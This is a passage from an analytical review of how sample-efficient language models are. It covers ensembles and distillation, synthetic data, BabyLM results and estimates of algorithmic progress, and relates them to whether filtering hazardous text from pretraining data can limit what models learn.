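Varying the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, makes this possible. The rate rises and falls in cycles of two passes over the text. As it falls, the parameters settle at good values, and the researchers save a copy of the model. When the rate jumps up again, the parameters move away and later settle at different values. Two training runs of 64 cycles each together produce 128 copies, which differ enough to be worth combining.

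Each new copy also learns from the one before it. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next, but here each copy is also trained to match the probabilities its predecessor gave to all the other tokens. These probabilities carry information about which words could plausibly have appeared in the same place. Finally, the researchers weight each copy in the ensemble by testing combinations on a small set of text that none of the copies trained on. Some copies that are mediocre individually get a large weight because they make up for the others' mistakes.

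With 256 passes, the same number as the original ensemble, the recipe reached a multiplier of about 12. Using 960 passes, almost four times the computation, raised the multiplier only to 12.9. Repeated passes are also known to make models memorise some of their text word for word.

Mandal and colleagues report a higher multiplier, 16, for average accuracy on three sets of test questions, but this figure is less reliable. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the multiplier fell from 17.0 to 14.7 when the researchers increased the number of passes, because accuracy dropped by half a percentage point. The standard error on each set is about one point, so chance alone could change the multiplier this much.

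The Slowrun figures can't be compared directly with those of Kim and colleagues either, because the baselines differ. Kim and colleagues measure their gains against a standard recipe that they had already tuned for training repeatedly on the same text, whereas Q Labs measures against nanochat, a simple public training program. Some of the difference between 5 and 13 may come from the choice of baseline.

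### Making new text from old

Models can also generate extra training text. In many methods a stronger model writes this text, which brings in knowledge from that model's own training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided this by training the model that writes the text on the original corpus alone.

Yang and colleagues first searched the corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They then trained a model to produce the second document of a pair when given the first. Finally, they gave the model documents from across the corpus and added what it wrote to the training text. The model wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans, for example, when given a post recommending coffee houses in San Diego. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a model doesn't directly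 learn how documents relate to one another. The researchers think their method works because the model has to identify the idea behind the first document before it can write another document about that idea.

In the smaller of two experiments, three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model were each trained on 200 billion tokens. The first repeated 10 billion tokens of real text 20 times, the second combined repetition of that text with 75 billion synthetic tokens, and the third used 200 billion tokens of real text without repetition. Compared with repetition alone, adding synthetic text raised average accuracy on question-answering tests by 2.3 points, and using more real text raised it by 5.5. The synthetic text therefore gave 42 per cent of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text.

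If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, which Yang and colleagues say is typical, the synthetic text helped as much as multiplying the data by about 3.5. That is less than 42 per cent of 20 because each further increase in data helps less than the one before.

The second experiment used 50 billion unique tokens and a training budget of a trillion tokens. The method delivered 48 per cent of the benefit of more real text, but the comparison was easier because the researchers had only 482 billion unique tokens for the version trained on more real text, about ten times what the method used. The gains were also small, at 0.8 points for the method and 1.7 for more real text. The effect on next-token prediction was weaker still. On one collection of web text, the method lowered perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, by 0.02, while more real data lowered it by 0.12. In the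 smaller experiment, the method had achieved about half of the reduction that more real data gave on the same text. These results give little reason to expect the benefit to hold at the scale of a frontier model.

Automated checks also found false statements in 15 per cent of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 9 per cent in the larger one, compared with 2 per cent of real documents. A model that learns a dangerous procedure from such text might get some of the steps wrong.

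### Training on patterns without language

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data that contained no language. The data came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change at each step according to a rule about their neighbours. Each grid had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random parameters supplied the rule. Lee and colleagues turned the successive grids into a sequence of tokens and trained the model to predict the next token. This stage, called pre-pretraining, came before any training on text.

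Every sequence follows a different rule, so the model must work out the rule from what it has already seen to predict the sequence well. The researchers believe this teaches general skills, such as tracking distant connections, that the model can later use on language. Their finding that most of the benefit came from the network's attention layers supports this.

Models first trained on 164 million synthetic tokens from the automata reached an ordinary model's final loss with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, counting the synthetic ones. Using automata data in this preliminary stage even worked better than using the same amount of additional text. This result was surprising enough that the comparison needed checking.

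In October, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, finding that training on automata first improved perplexity by 5.4 per cent. They then started the numbers that represent each token at much smaller random values. Both models improved, but the one without automata improved more, which closed the gap between them.

Automata data still gave a small benefit when it was added to a fixed amount of text and the extra computation wasn't counted. The benefit appeared with 50 million and 100 million tokens of text but was gone by a billion. When all methods used the same total computation, automata data never achieved a lower loss than ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating that text was a better use of computation. The models also forgot what they had learned from the automata once training on language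 began. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve performance on language.

Lee and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the effect of scale depended on the text. On a collection of educational web pages, the improvement in perplexity grew from 4 per cent at 1.6 billion parameters to 6 per cent at 3 billion. On a more general web collection, it fell from 8.6 per cent at 400 million parameters to 5.8 per cent at 3 billion. Stern and colleagues didn't repeat the 3-billion-parameter runs with the better starting values, so a benefit at that size remains possible. But the best current estimate of the multiplier is close to 1 when the comparison model is well set up.

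### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to predict hidden tokens in a text, instead of always predicting the next one. Different tokens can be hidden on each pass, so the model trains on a somewhat different task each time the text is repeated. This plausibly gives it an advantage when text is scarce and computation is plentiful.

When text is plentiful, the same property makes these models need more data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that a compute-optimal diffusion model should be smaller than the Chinchilla law implies and train on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text. The scaling exponents for model size and data are similar to those for ordinary models, so diffusion doesn't appear to fundamentally change how models scale.

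### What this does to the gap

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training corpus contains about 62,000 times as many words as a keen reader takes in by the age of 20. A multiplier of 12.9 would reduce that ratio to about 4,800. The Slowrun models show the remaining gap more directly, because they train on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is no more than a child may take in before adolescence. After 960 passes over this text, the best ensemble correctly answered 49 per cent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

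Combining methods would help less than multiplying their figures suggests, because many of them exploit the same effect. The starting ensemble in *q0* already used repetition, strong regularisation (techniques such as weight decay) and several models, and improved data efficiency by a factor of 10. The new techniques multiplied that gain by only 1.3. Yang and colleagues describe their synthetic text as a kind of self-distillation, so its gains may overlap with those from distillation. If we multiply the best Slowrun result by 3.5 for synthetic text and by 1.6 for cellular automata, ignoring the evidence against the latter, we get about 72. Even with that gain, DeepSeek's corpus would be equivalent to all the language that 860 keen readers take in by the age of 20.

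It is also uncertain whether the gains at 100 or 200 million tokens would carry over to trillions. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar advantage each time. The loss curves they fitted for their different recipes fall at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, and level off at almost the same loss, between 1.89 and 1.96. If the rates and final losses are in fact equal, the multiplier stays the same for any amount of text.

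However, a frontier corpus of 33 trillion tokens is 20,000 times larger than their largest test, and small differences matter at that scale. If their curve for the standard recipe held that far, limited data would add only about 0.1 to its loss. The recipes' fitted final losses differ by up to 0.07. A real difference of that size could eliminate most of the advantage or greatly increase it, depending on which recipe had the lower final loss.

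The computation required would be enormous in any case. Each model in Kim and colleagues' best ensemble has 140 times the compute-optimal number of parameters. Training five such models with 16 passes each takes about 11,000 times as much computation as one compute-optimal run on the same text. They cite a fourfold yearly increase in the computation used for pretraining. At that rate, it would be almost seven years before the industry could apply their recipe to a corpus as large as today's.

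Someone who wants to teach a model a single hazardous subject wouldn't face this cost, because there is little relevant text. Results at 100 million tokens are more informative for that purpose than forecasts for trillions, though even 100 million tokens equals 750 textbooks. Except for the one from the mathematics experiment, these multipliers describe average performance on general text and questions. They don't show how many documents a model needs before it can use a rare subject that appears in only a handful of them.

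## Models trained on a hundred million words or fewer

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child takes in before adolescence. Academic researchers started it in 2023 to study how people learn language and to make pretraining research possible on a university budget. The organisers test grammar, everyday knowledge and reasoning separately, which gives more detail than a single data multiplier. So far, models trained on this little text have learned grammar much better than facts about the world.

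### What the rules limit

The BabyLM Challenge has two main tracks, Strict, with a limit of 100 million words, and Strict-Small, with a limit of 10 million. Entrants can build their own corpus or use the official one. The larger official corpus contains 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million from the Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million of other conversation (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

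In the first two rounds, entrants could train on their corpus as many times as they liked. In 2024, models that made more passes did better, which favoured teams with more hardware. Since 2025 the organisers have limited total exposure, counting repeats, to a billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small, which usually means ten passes. The best Slowrun recipe makes 960 passes and would be far over the limit.

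There is no cap on computation itself, so a team can still train a larger model or try many settings. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that entrants would find it harder to count arithmetic operations than words, and that by some estimates the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child has available.

Entrants may also use a second model as a teacher, for example to write training text or to mark the student's work. Text from the teacher counts towards the word limit, but the teacher's own training data doesn't. The student isn't allowed to learn from the teacher's probabilities. In 2025 the permitted teachers included versions of Meta's Llama 3, so a student may benefit indirectly from the trillions of tokens used to train them.

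### What the tests measure

Most of the tests compare probabilities. Each item in BLiMP, the main grammar test, has two versions of a sentence, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The model gets the item right if it assigns the grammatical version a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world in a similar way, by checking whether a change in the context changes which continuation is more probable.

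Entity Tracking describes objects going into and out of numbered boxes, then offers five descriptions of what one box contains. COMPS checks whether a made-up creature inherits the properties of the category it belongs to. The organisers allow fine-tuning for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, because the models can't do the tasks without it. The tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

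Since 2025 the organisers have also scored models on human-likeness. The scores measure whether people take longer to read the words a model gives low probability, and whether models learn words in the same order as children. The organisers keep some tests secret until shortly before the deadline, which makes it harder to tune a model to them.

### The first two winners

The early BabyLM winners used masked training, in which the model predicts hidden tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. Google's BERT made this older alternative to next-token prediction popular in 2018.

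LTG-BERT, the architecture behind the 2023 winner, is a version of BERT for small corpora. It hides runs of neighbouring tokens instead of isolated ones, so the model can't simply fill in part of a word from the rest of it. It also represents a token's identity and position separately, and normalises the signals inside the network more often. According to *BabyLLM Challenge Findings*, a summary of the first round, the winner beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three of four evaluations, despite being trained on so little text. This result depends heavily on the choice of tests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes BabyLM as a competition to do well on specific syntactic benchmarks, and much of what a large model learns from trillions of tokens is of no use on them.

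GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, trains one network on both masked and next-token prediction. A masked model normally predicts a hidden token at that token's own position, while a next-token model predicts it at the position before. GPT-BERT moves the masked predictions back by one position so that the same network can do both. Masking probably helps with small corpora for the same reason diffusion does, because the model sees a different version of the text on each pass.

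### The 2025 round

For 2025, Charpentier and colleagues retrained GPT-BERT under the ten-pass limit and used it as a baseline. They also trained a small GPT-2, an ordinary next-token model, as a simple comparison. The table shows the average score on the language tests, excluding human-likeness.

| Track | Best competition entry | Score | Best baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (100 million words) | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | GPT-BERT | 63.0 |
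| Strict-Small (10 million) | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | GPT-BERT | 57.3 |
| Interaction with a teacher | BLM | 54.4 | SimPO | 54.1 |
| Text and images | BitMar | 49.0 | Flamingo | 55.8 |

Simple Diffusion, a masked diffusion model, won the Strict prize even though it scored almost five points lower than the previous year's winner. In Strict-Small, AMLM-Hard-Decay, also a masked model, improved on GPT-BERT by one point. It chooses which tokens to hide based on how poorly it currently predicts them, so it trains more on what it hasn't learned.

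CLASS-IT, which fine-tunes a small model on instructions and answers, won a separate prize for human-likeness in the Strict track. It scored 20.4, below the best baseline's 26.5. MoEP, which sends different tokens through different parts of the network, won the human-likeness prize in the Strict-Small track. It scored 31.5, well above the best baseline's 19.8.

The GPT-2 scores give a rough idea of how much the method matters. GPT-2 averaged 49.1 with 10 million words and 55.4 with 100 million. AMLM-Hard-Decay beat the second score with only 10 million words, so on this average a better method helped more than a tenfold increase in text. Some of the advantage may come from the test, where masked models can use the text on both sides of a word. But GPT-BERT, tested as an ordinary next-token predictor, also averaged 56.1 with 10 million words. The organisers call their GPT-2 naive, and a carefully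 tuned one would probably have narrowed the difference.

More computation led to clearly higher scores in 2024, but it no longer did in the two text-only tracks. This is probably because of the limit on repetition, since extra passes over the training data had been an easy way to use more computation to raise scores.

### The 2026 round

The organisers scheduled the fourth round to finish in October 2026 at a workshop in Budapest, alongside the language-processing conference EMNLP. They added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. The workshop's prizes are decided separately from the public leaderboard, but the leaderboard shows how well the entries performed.

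On 8 September the leading Strict-Small model had an overall score of 42.25, and the best model from any other team had 41.80. These scores include human-likeness and a changed set of tests, so they aren't evidence that models got worse since 2025. The differences between teams were small. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* lists eight models from other teams, all within 1.13 points of each other.

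An AI system called Qiushi Engine, from Zhejiang University, designed the leading model and ran the experiments behind it. In the final stage of training, the model receives a passage together with a restatement of it. The procedure hides more of the words near the answer than usual, so the model has to use information from further back. It also keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text steady so that the model doesn't lose earlier abilities. The procedure raised the overall score by only 0.23 over the previous version, but it also beat ordinary continued training from the same starting model in both runs.

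### Ideas taken from children

Many entrants have tried to copy how children learn, most often with a curriculum that puts easy text before hard text. Curricula were again the most common approach in 2025, but the best entries changed the architecture or the training task instead. Charpentier and colleagues report that choosing examples by their effect on the model, or by how uncertain the model was about them, worked better than human-designed orderings. The gains came from grouping similar examples, and it didn't much matter whether easy or hard ones came first.

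Ordering the training text does sometimes help, though not dependably. In some 2025 experiments, models with fewer than 200 million parameters benefited from text ordered from simple to complex. A curriculum described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) added 8.5 points on a supplementary set of language tests but slightly lowered accuracy on BLiMP.

Training on images as well as text has worked less well. No entry beat the image-and-text baselines in 2024, and the only image-and-text entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the visual tests, against 49.7 for the best baseline. One workshop study found that training with images made a model worse at grammar, and that blending its parameters with those of a text-only model partly reversed the decline. These results are weak evidence about whether sight helps children learn language. The organisers supplied ready-made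 image representations that may have held the models back, and a captioned still picture is a poor substitute for being among the things that people are talking about.

Interaction has had more success. BLM, the 2025 winner, writes the continuation of a story, and a Llama model scores it for coherence, readability and creativity. The scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. After less than a million words of this training, BLM wrote more coherent stories and tracked entities better. The organisers compare these gains to those from training on 100 million words. But BLM's average on the language tests was a point below that of the simple GPT-2 in the Strict track. No interaction entry outperformed the Strict models, which is one reason Choshen and colleagues merged the tracks in 2026.

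The organisers are cautious about drawing conclusions about children from the good scores. Choshen and colleagues write that the 2024 link between computation and performance "runs counter to the goals of BabyLM", partly because they consider hundreds of repetitions of every text implausible for a child. The limit on passes dealt with the repetition, but the successful training tasks still hardly resemble how children learn. GPT-BERT's masked training hides 30 per cent of the tokens at first and 15 per cent by the end, unlike the speech children hear. The models also learn in a different order. Children start using "a" before "the", while in one 2025 comparison the models learned "the" first.

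None of this makes the methods less relevant to data exclusion, where it doesn't matter whether a child could have learned the same way.

### Grammar and knowledge

By May 2026 the best Strict model had reached 80.75 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Some models in the 2025 round had already done about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they trailed both it and people on GLUE. On EWoK, which tests world knowledge, the highest score on the Strict leaderboard was 59.54 per cent when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* appeared. Random guessing gives 50 per cent on both BLiMP and EWoK, so the best BLiMP score covers about 60 per cent of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, and the best EWoK score about 20 per cent.

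With 10 million words the contrast is sharper. These are the ranges for the ten leading models that *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* compares:

| Test | Random guessing | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50% | 67.1–73.1% |
| Entity Tracking (what is in which box) | about 20% | 16.6–29.4% |
| Global PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 37.5% | 36.1–40.7% |

A likely explanation is that the training text contains far more examples of grammatical rules than of everyday facts. A hundred million words might make ten million sentences, and a large share of them show a verb agreeing with its subject. The same corpus might mention only a few times that a wet floor is slippery. Children's stories and film dialogue leave much of this knowledge unstated because the audience already has it.

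The tests exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Entrants have had years to improve their BLiMP scores, but Global PIQA was a hidden test announced shortly before the deadline, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). The models are also small, which leaves little room to store facts. The organisers' GPT-BERT has 31 million parameters in Strict-Small and about 120 million in Strict. The Slowrun ensemble learned some school science from a similar amount of text, using much larger models and many more passes.

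But missing facts can't be the whole explanation. Each Entity Tracking question contains all the information the model needs, and when the organisers added tests in 2025, they left out tasks that a model couldn't reasonably learn from the corpus. Models also have trouble understanding what people imply. In a 2025 benchmark of conversational norms, models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million but worse than children. The models were weakest at judging whether a speaker had said too much or too little.

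These models are worst at learning the kind of material that makes up most of an expert subject. A student of organic chemistry has to remember thousands of facts, many of which a textbook gives only once, and combine several of them to plan a synthesis. Nothing in BabyLM comes close to that, so learning chemistry from scratch on a human-sized corpus would be a far greater advance than learning English grammar from the same corpus.

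A filtered frontier model doesn't start from scratch, however, so BabyLM is much weaker evidence of what such a model could learn from a few documents. When Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace fine-tuning in the GLUE tests with prompts, they found that models trained on so little text had no robust in-context learning. They cite research in which the internal mechanism behind in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A Strict model sees only about 1.3 billion tokens, counting repeats. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was pretrained on 33 trillion, would have passed 5 billion within the first 0.02% of its pretraining.

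## How fast the gap is closing, and the forecasts

By most estimates, developers need several times less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. Much of the saving seems to come from better training text, and there is little evidence that models have become much better at learning from the same text. If sample efficiency doubled every year, a 100,000-fold gap would close in about 17 years. Published improvements to training recipes have probably raised it more slowly than that, though a single discovery could make any such calculation wrong.

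### Less computation, better text or fewer tokens

The gap has widened if measured only by the amount of text. Training corpora have grown enormously since GPT-3, while people hear and read about as much as they did in 2020. But developers used the extra text to make models perform better, so the wider gap doesn't show that models have become less sample-efficient.

A developer can reach a given level of performance with fewer resources by saving computation, choosing more useful text, or building a model that learns more from the same text. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves computation but not text. Removing spam from a corpus lets a model reach a given test score after fewer tokens, but only because the remaining tokens are more useful.

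*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example of a better learner. It added Canon layers, small components that pass information between neighbouring tokens, to a model with 8 billion parameters. The model matched the ordinary version's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 30 per cent fewer tokens, which is a data multiplier of 1.4. The saving showed no sign of shrinking across three model sizes, but closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 32 independent improvements of this size.

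Only improvements in how much a model learns from the same data directly threaten data exclusion. Training with less compute or on a better-chosen corpus doesn't make a model learn more from the hazardous documents that a filter misses, although a developer might use the saved compute to train a larger model, which would learn more from them.

Most published estimates are of computation, which can be converted only roughly to text. In compute-optimal training, parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, and computation is proportional to their product. If an improvement cuts computation by a factor of k and reduces parameters and tokens equally, it cuts text by a factor of √k, so a ninefold saving in computation is a threefold saving in text. For changes such as mixture-of-experts, this conversion overstates the saving in text.

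### Estimates of past progress

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each parameter and each token can count for more every year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated over the period, that rate implies a saving in computation of about 22,000-fold, though no comparison in their dataset shows one that large.

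Their formula also has a separate rate for data. Its central values imply that the text needed for a given loss halved about every nine months, while the number of parameters needed hardly changed. These estimates are too uncertain to be strong evidence of rapid progress in sample efficiency. The confidence interval for the data rate includes zero, and one of the researchers later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure can shift most of the estimated efficiency gain from data to parameters. Ho and colleagues also say their method can't distinguish improvements in the text from improvements in how models use it.

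Even the estimate for computation may be badly biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that how much computation a developer uses may depend on how good its methods are. The dataset doesn't record the quality of those methods, so a statistical fit may not separate their effect from that of computation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

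In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments. They trained small versions of the modern transformer, the design behind most language models, and of the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. They also trained a transformer without several improvements made since 2017. At the smallest scale, all the tested changes combined reduced computation 7.9-fold compared with the LSTM. Multiplying the gains from each change gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlapped.

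The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the training budget. The total reduction in computation, projected to 2023 budgets, was 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM accounted for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla law's better balance between model size and amount of text for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so these figures depend on a long extrapolation. They are also weak evidence about sample efficiency, because Gundlach and colleagues measured computation and didn't experiment with different datasets.

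If they are right, much of the apparent yearly progress comes from the same few inventions saving more compute as training budgets grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites figures from the first version of the study, which projected a 21,400-fold saving between 2017 and 2025. The saving would have been only 155-fold if training budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twofold relative to an ordinary transformer.

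Byrnes gives a lower estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Leaving aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks better learning algorithms have improved computational efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He counts gains from better data, methods for handling long prompts, and engineering that makes better use of particular chips separately.

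Byrnes checks this against nanochat, the public training program that Q Labs uses as its baseline. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat can train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose several of them to fit that total, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

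Epoch AI's newsletter gives a much higher estimate, with the computation needed falling about 10-fold a year (80 per cent range 2 to 50). This figure includes training after the pretraining stage. It would imply a million-fold improvement in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs. The newsletter attributes most of the improvement to data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 3 per cent of the training computation. But such comparisons usually leave out the computation used to train the teacher, and they don't count the teacher's training text.

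### Did the progress come from data?

In June 2026, Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI has improved mainly because developers added more varied and better data. He doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the last few years.

Patel also counts reinforcement learning as a way of using computation to make training data. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker identifies the successful attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like them. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, which Patel thinks is why companies also buy so many worked examples from experts.

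As evidence, Patel points to how quickly competitors catch up. He cites Epoch AI's finding that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but it can't copy the developer's training settings or architecture details that way. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those secrets were driving progress.

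How much distillation helps is disputed. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, writes that Chinese developers aren't using the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He thinks it would be too expensive and wouldn't help much. He notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of using its models in this way, but says this doesn't show that the effect was large. His objection applies only to this use of distillation, and training on a stronger model's written answers could still help a great deal.

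Competitors seem to be catching up while spending much less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It raises both distillation and talent as possible ways to compete. Skilled researchers can reproduce methods they have read about or used elsewhere, so fast catching up is weak evidence that data matters more than methods.

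Patel's later experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), is better evidence. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on every pairing of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text collections ranged from pages linked by Reddit users to a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. In the largest training runs, the newest text reduced the computation needed for a given score on ten easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

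Patel and Han report a yearly gain from changing the recipe and the text together that compounds to about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains. Better recipes and better text therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a millionth of the budget of a frontier model in 2024. Patel and Han think careful selection of text matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for junk. They also suspect that new recipes helped mainly by letting developers train very large models without the process breaking down, a benefit that no small experiment would reveal.

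Other developers report similar savings from text. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, filtering for educational pages made training about eight times more token-efficient, and OLMo 3 matched Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B with about a sixth of the tokens. The OLMo 3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the two models also differ in other ways.

In a reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, oneill c accepts the gap and calls pretraining grotesque, but objects that Patel is "measuring the wrong loop". Pretraining does happen only once for each model, and none of these experiments measures marginal sample efficiency, which could have improved a good deal without changing any of the estimates above.

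### Scarce text as an incentive

Developers have little reason to use less text while they can easily collect more. Patel adds that a company can profit from even an extremely inefficient model, because it trains the model once and then sells its work across billions of sessions. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth training.

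Data may be replacing computation as the main constraint on the best language models. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports a 2025 discussion in which OpenAI's team said that computation was no longer the main constraint on its best models. The team estimated that language models are about 100,000 times less data-efficient than people. This rough estimate falls within the range found by comparing how many words models and people learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. Progress continued in 2025 anyway, partly because of reinforcement learning.

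By a rough calculation, public text could soon run short. If training computation keeps growing about fourfold a year, compute-optimal training will need about twice as many tokens every year. One large public collection of web text contains 240 trillion tokens before filtering. A corpus that started at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens and doubled every year would outgrow that collection in about three years.

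Filtering would bring that date forward, while repetition, private documents and synthetic text would push it back. Patel and Han warn that better filtering can't keep producing gains indefinitely, because most of the newer collections they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages. They didn't test whether synthetic text can make up the shortfall, but say they have no particular reason to think it will fail.

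Q Labs argues that data will eventually limit AI because computation grows much faster than data. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since it works on learning from limited text. But its Slowrun challenge reached a data multiplier of 10 within weeks, which shows that progress can be fast when researchers make sample efficiency their goal.

### How long the gap would take to close

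Closing a 100,000-fold gap takes about 16.6 doublings of sample efficiency. The table also includes 1,000-fold and million-fold gaps, which are close to the smallest and largest gaps implied by the word counts.

| If the data multiplier doubles every | 1,000-fold gap closes in | 100,000-fold gap closes in | Million-fold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 10 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| Two years | 20 years | 33 years | 40 years |
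| Four years | 40 years | 66 years | 80 years |

The 100,000-fold gap would close around 2043, 2060 or 2093, depending on the doubling time assumed. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the doubling time, so these dates are not predictions.

The historical estimates differ widely. If we accept the uncertain data rate from Ho and colleagues, sample efficiency doubles every nine months and a 100,000-fold gap closes in about 13 years, although part of that progress would come from better text. Patel and Han found that new recipes reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.24 a year. Under the square-root rule, the data multiplier would then double about every six years, and the gap would take about a century to close. The Slowrun's data multiplier rose from 10 to 12.9 in three months. At that rate it would double every eight months, but the gain required several times more computation, and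 the Slowrun may soon run out of easy improvements.

The past rate may also be a poor guide because frontier developers weren't trying to use less text. If text becomes scarce, they could adopt existing methods, which would raise the multiplier once without starting a new trend. The known methods for using more computation to reduce the need for text give multipliers of 5 to 13 in small experiments, or about two to four doublings. The remaining 13 or so doublings would need new ideas.

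### Sudden advances and automated research

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain in computational efficiency came from one change of architecture, rather than from the many small improvements that a steady doubling time would require. They add that an invention whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers may overlook it until someone spends enough to test it at large scale.

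A method that solved the sample-efficiency problem could spread quickly once someone found it. A commenter on Knoche's essay points out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became a central part of training for every frontier model during 2025, and thinks a prototype of such a method could also reach frontier scale within a year. But no such prototype exists, and the commenter acknowledges that superintelligence may therefore not be close at all.

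Byrnes expects a future type of AI that doesn't get its abilities from training data in the way language models do and needs very little computation to train. He expects progress to be abrupt once researchers find it, because they tend to quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. He considers the small gains since the transformer weak evidence for this. According to Knoche, Yarrow Bouchard instead thinks human-level AI is far off because nobody knows how to close the gap.

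AI systems might also make the discovery themselves. Patel describes this as the leading developers' plan, but leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can solve the remaining research problems. Forethought thinks they can. It expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to be much faster and more numerous than people, but still worse at learning from little data, and to then search for better learning methods. Human brains show that such methods exist, and a method developed on digital tasks would probably work elsewhere, just as the transformer, developed for text, also worked for images and sound.

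One difficulty is that these systems would depend on what people have written about current methods. Models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, and a newly invented replacement would have none of these. The systems would have to write their own teaching material, and a few papers wouldn't be enough. Forethought expects this to slow progress early on but not stop it, and thinks AI will eventually match or exceed people's sample efficiency on real tasks. It is unsure whether training from scratch will achieve this, and is more confident in a combination of in-context learning, synthetic data and new approaches.

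A shortage of computation could be a bigger obstacle. If new methods help only in larger training runs, automated researchers can't make rapid progress without more chips. Forethought accepts that this could prevent an accelerating cycle altogether. Epoch AI's newsletter leans towards the view that it will, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance that automated AI research would cut the computation needed for a given capability 100,000-fold within a year. That forecast does not cover the amount of text needed.

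## What a filter misses and what a model learns from it

A short formula gives the recall a filter needs. Suppose the corpus contains H tokens of target material, the filter has recall r, and the model needs n tokens of target material to become dangerously competent. The filter leaves a residue of H(1 − r) tokens, so exclusion works only if

H(1 − r) < n

which is the same as

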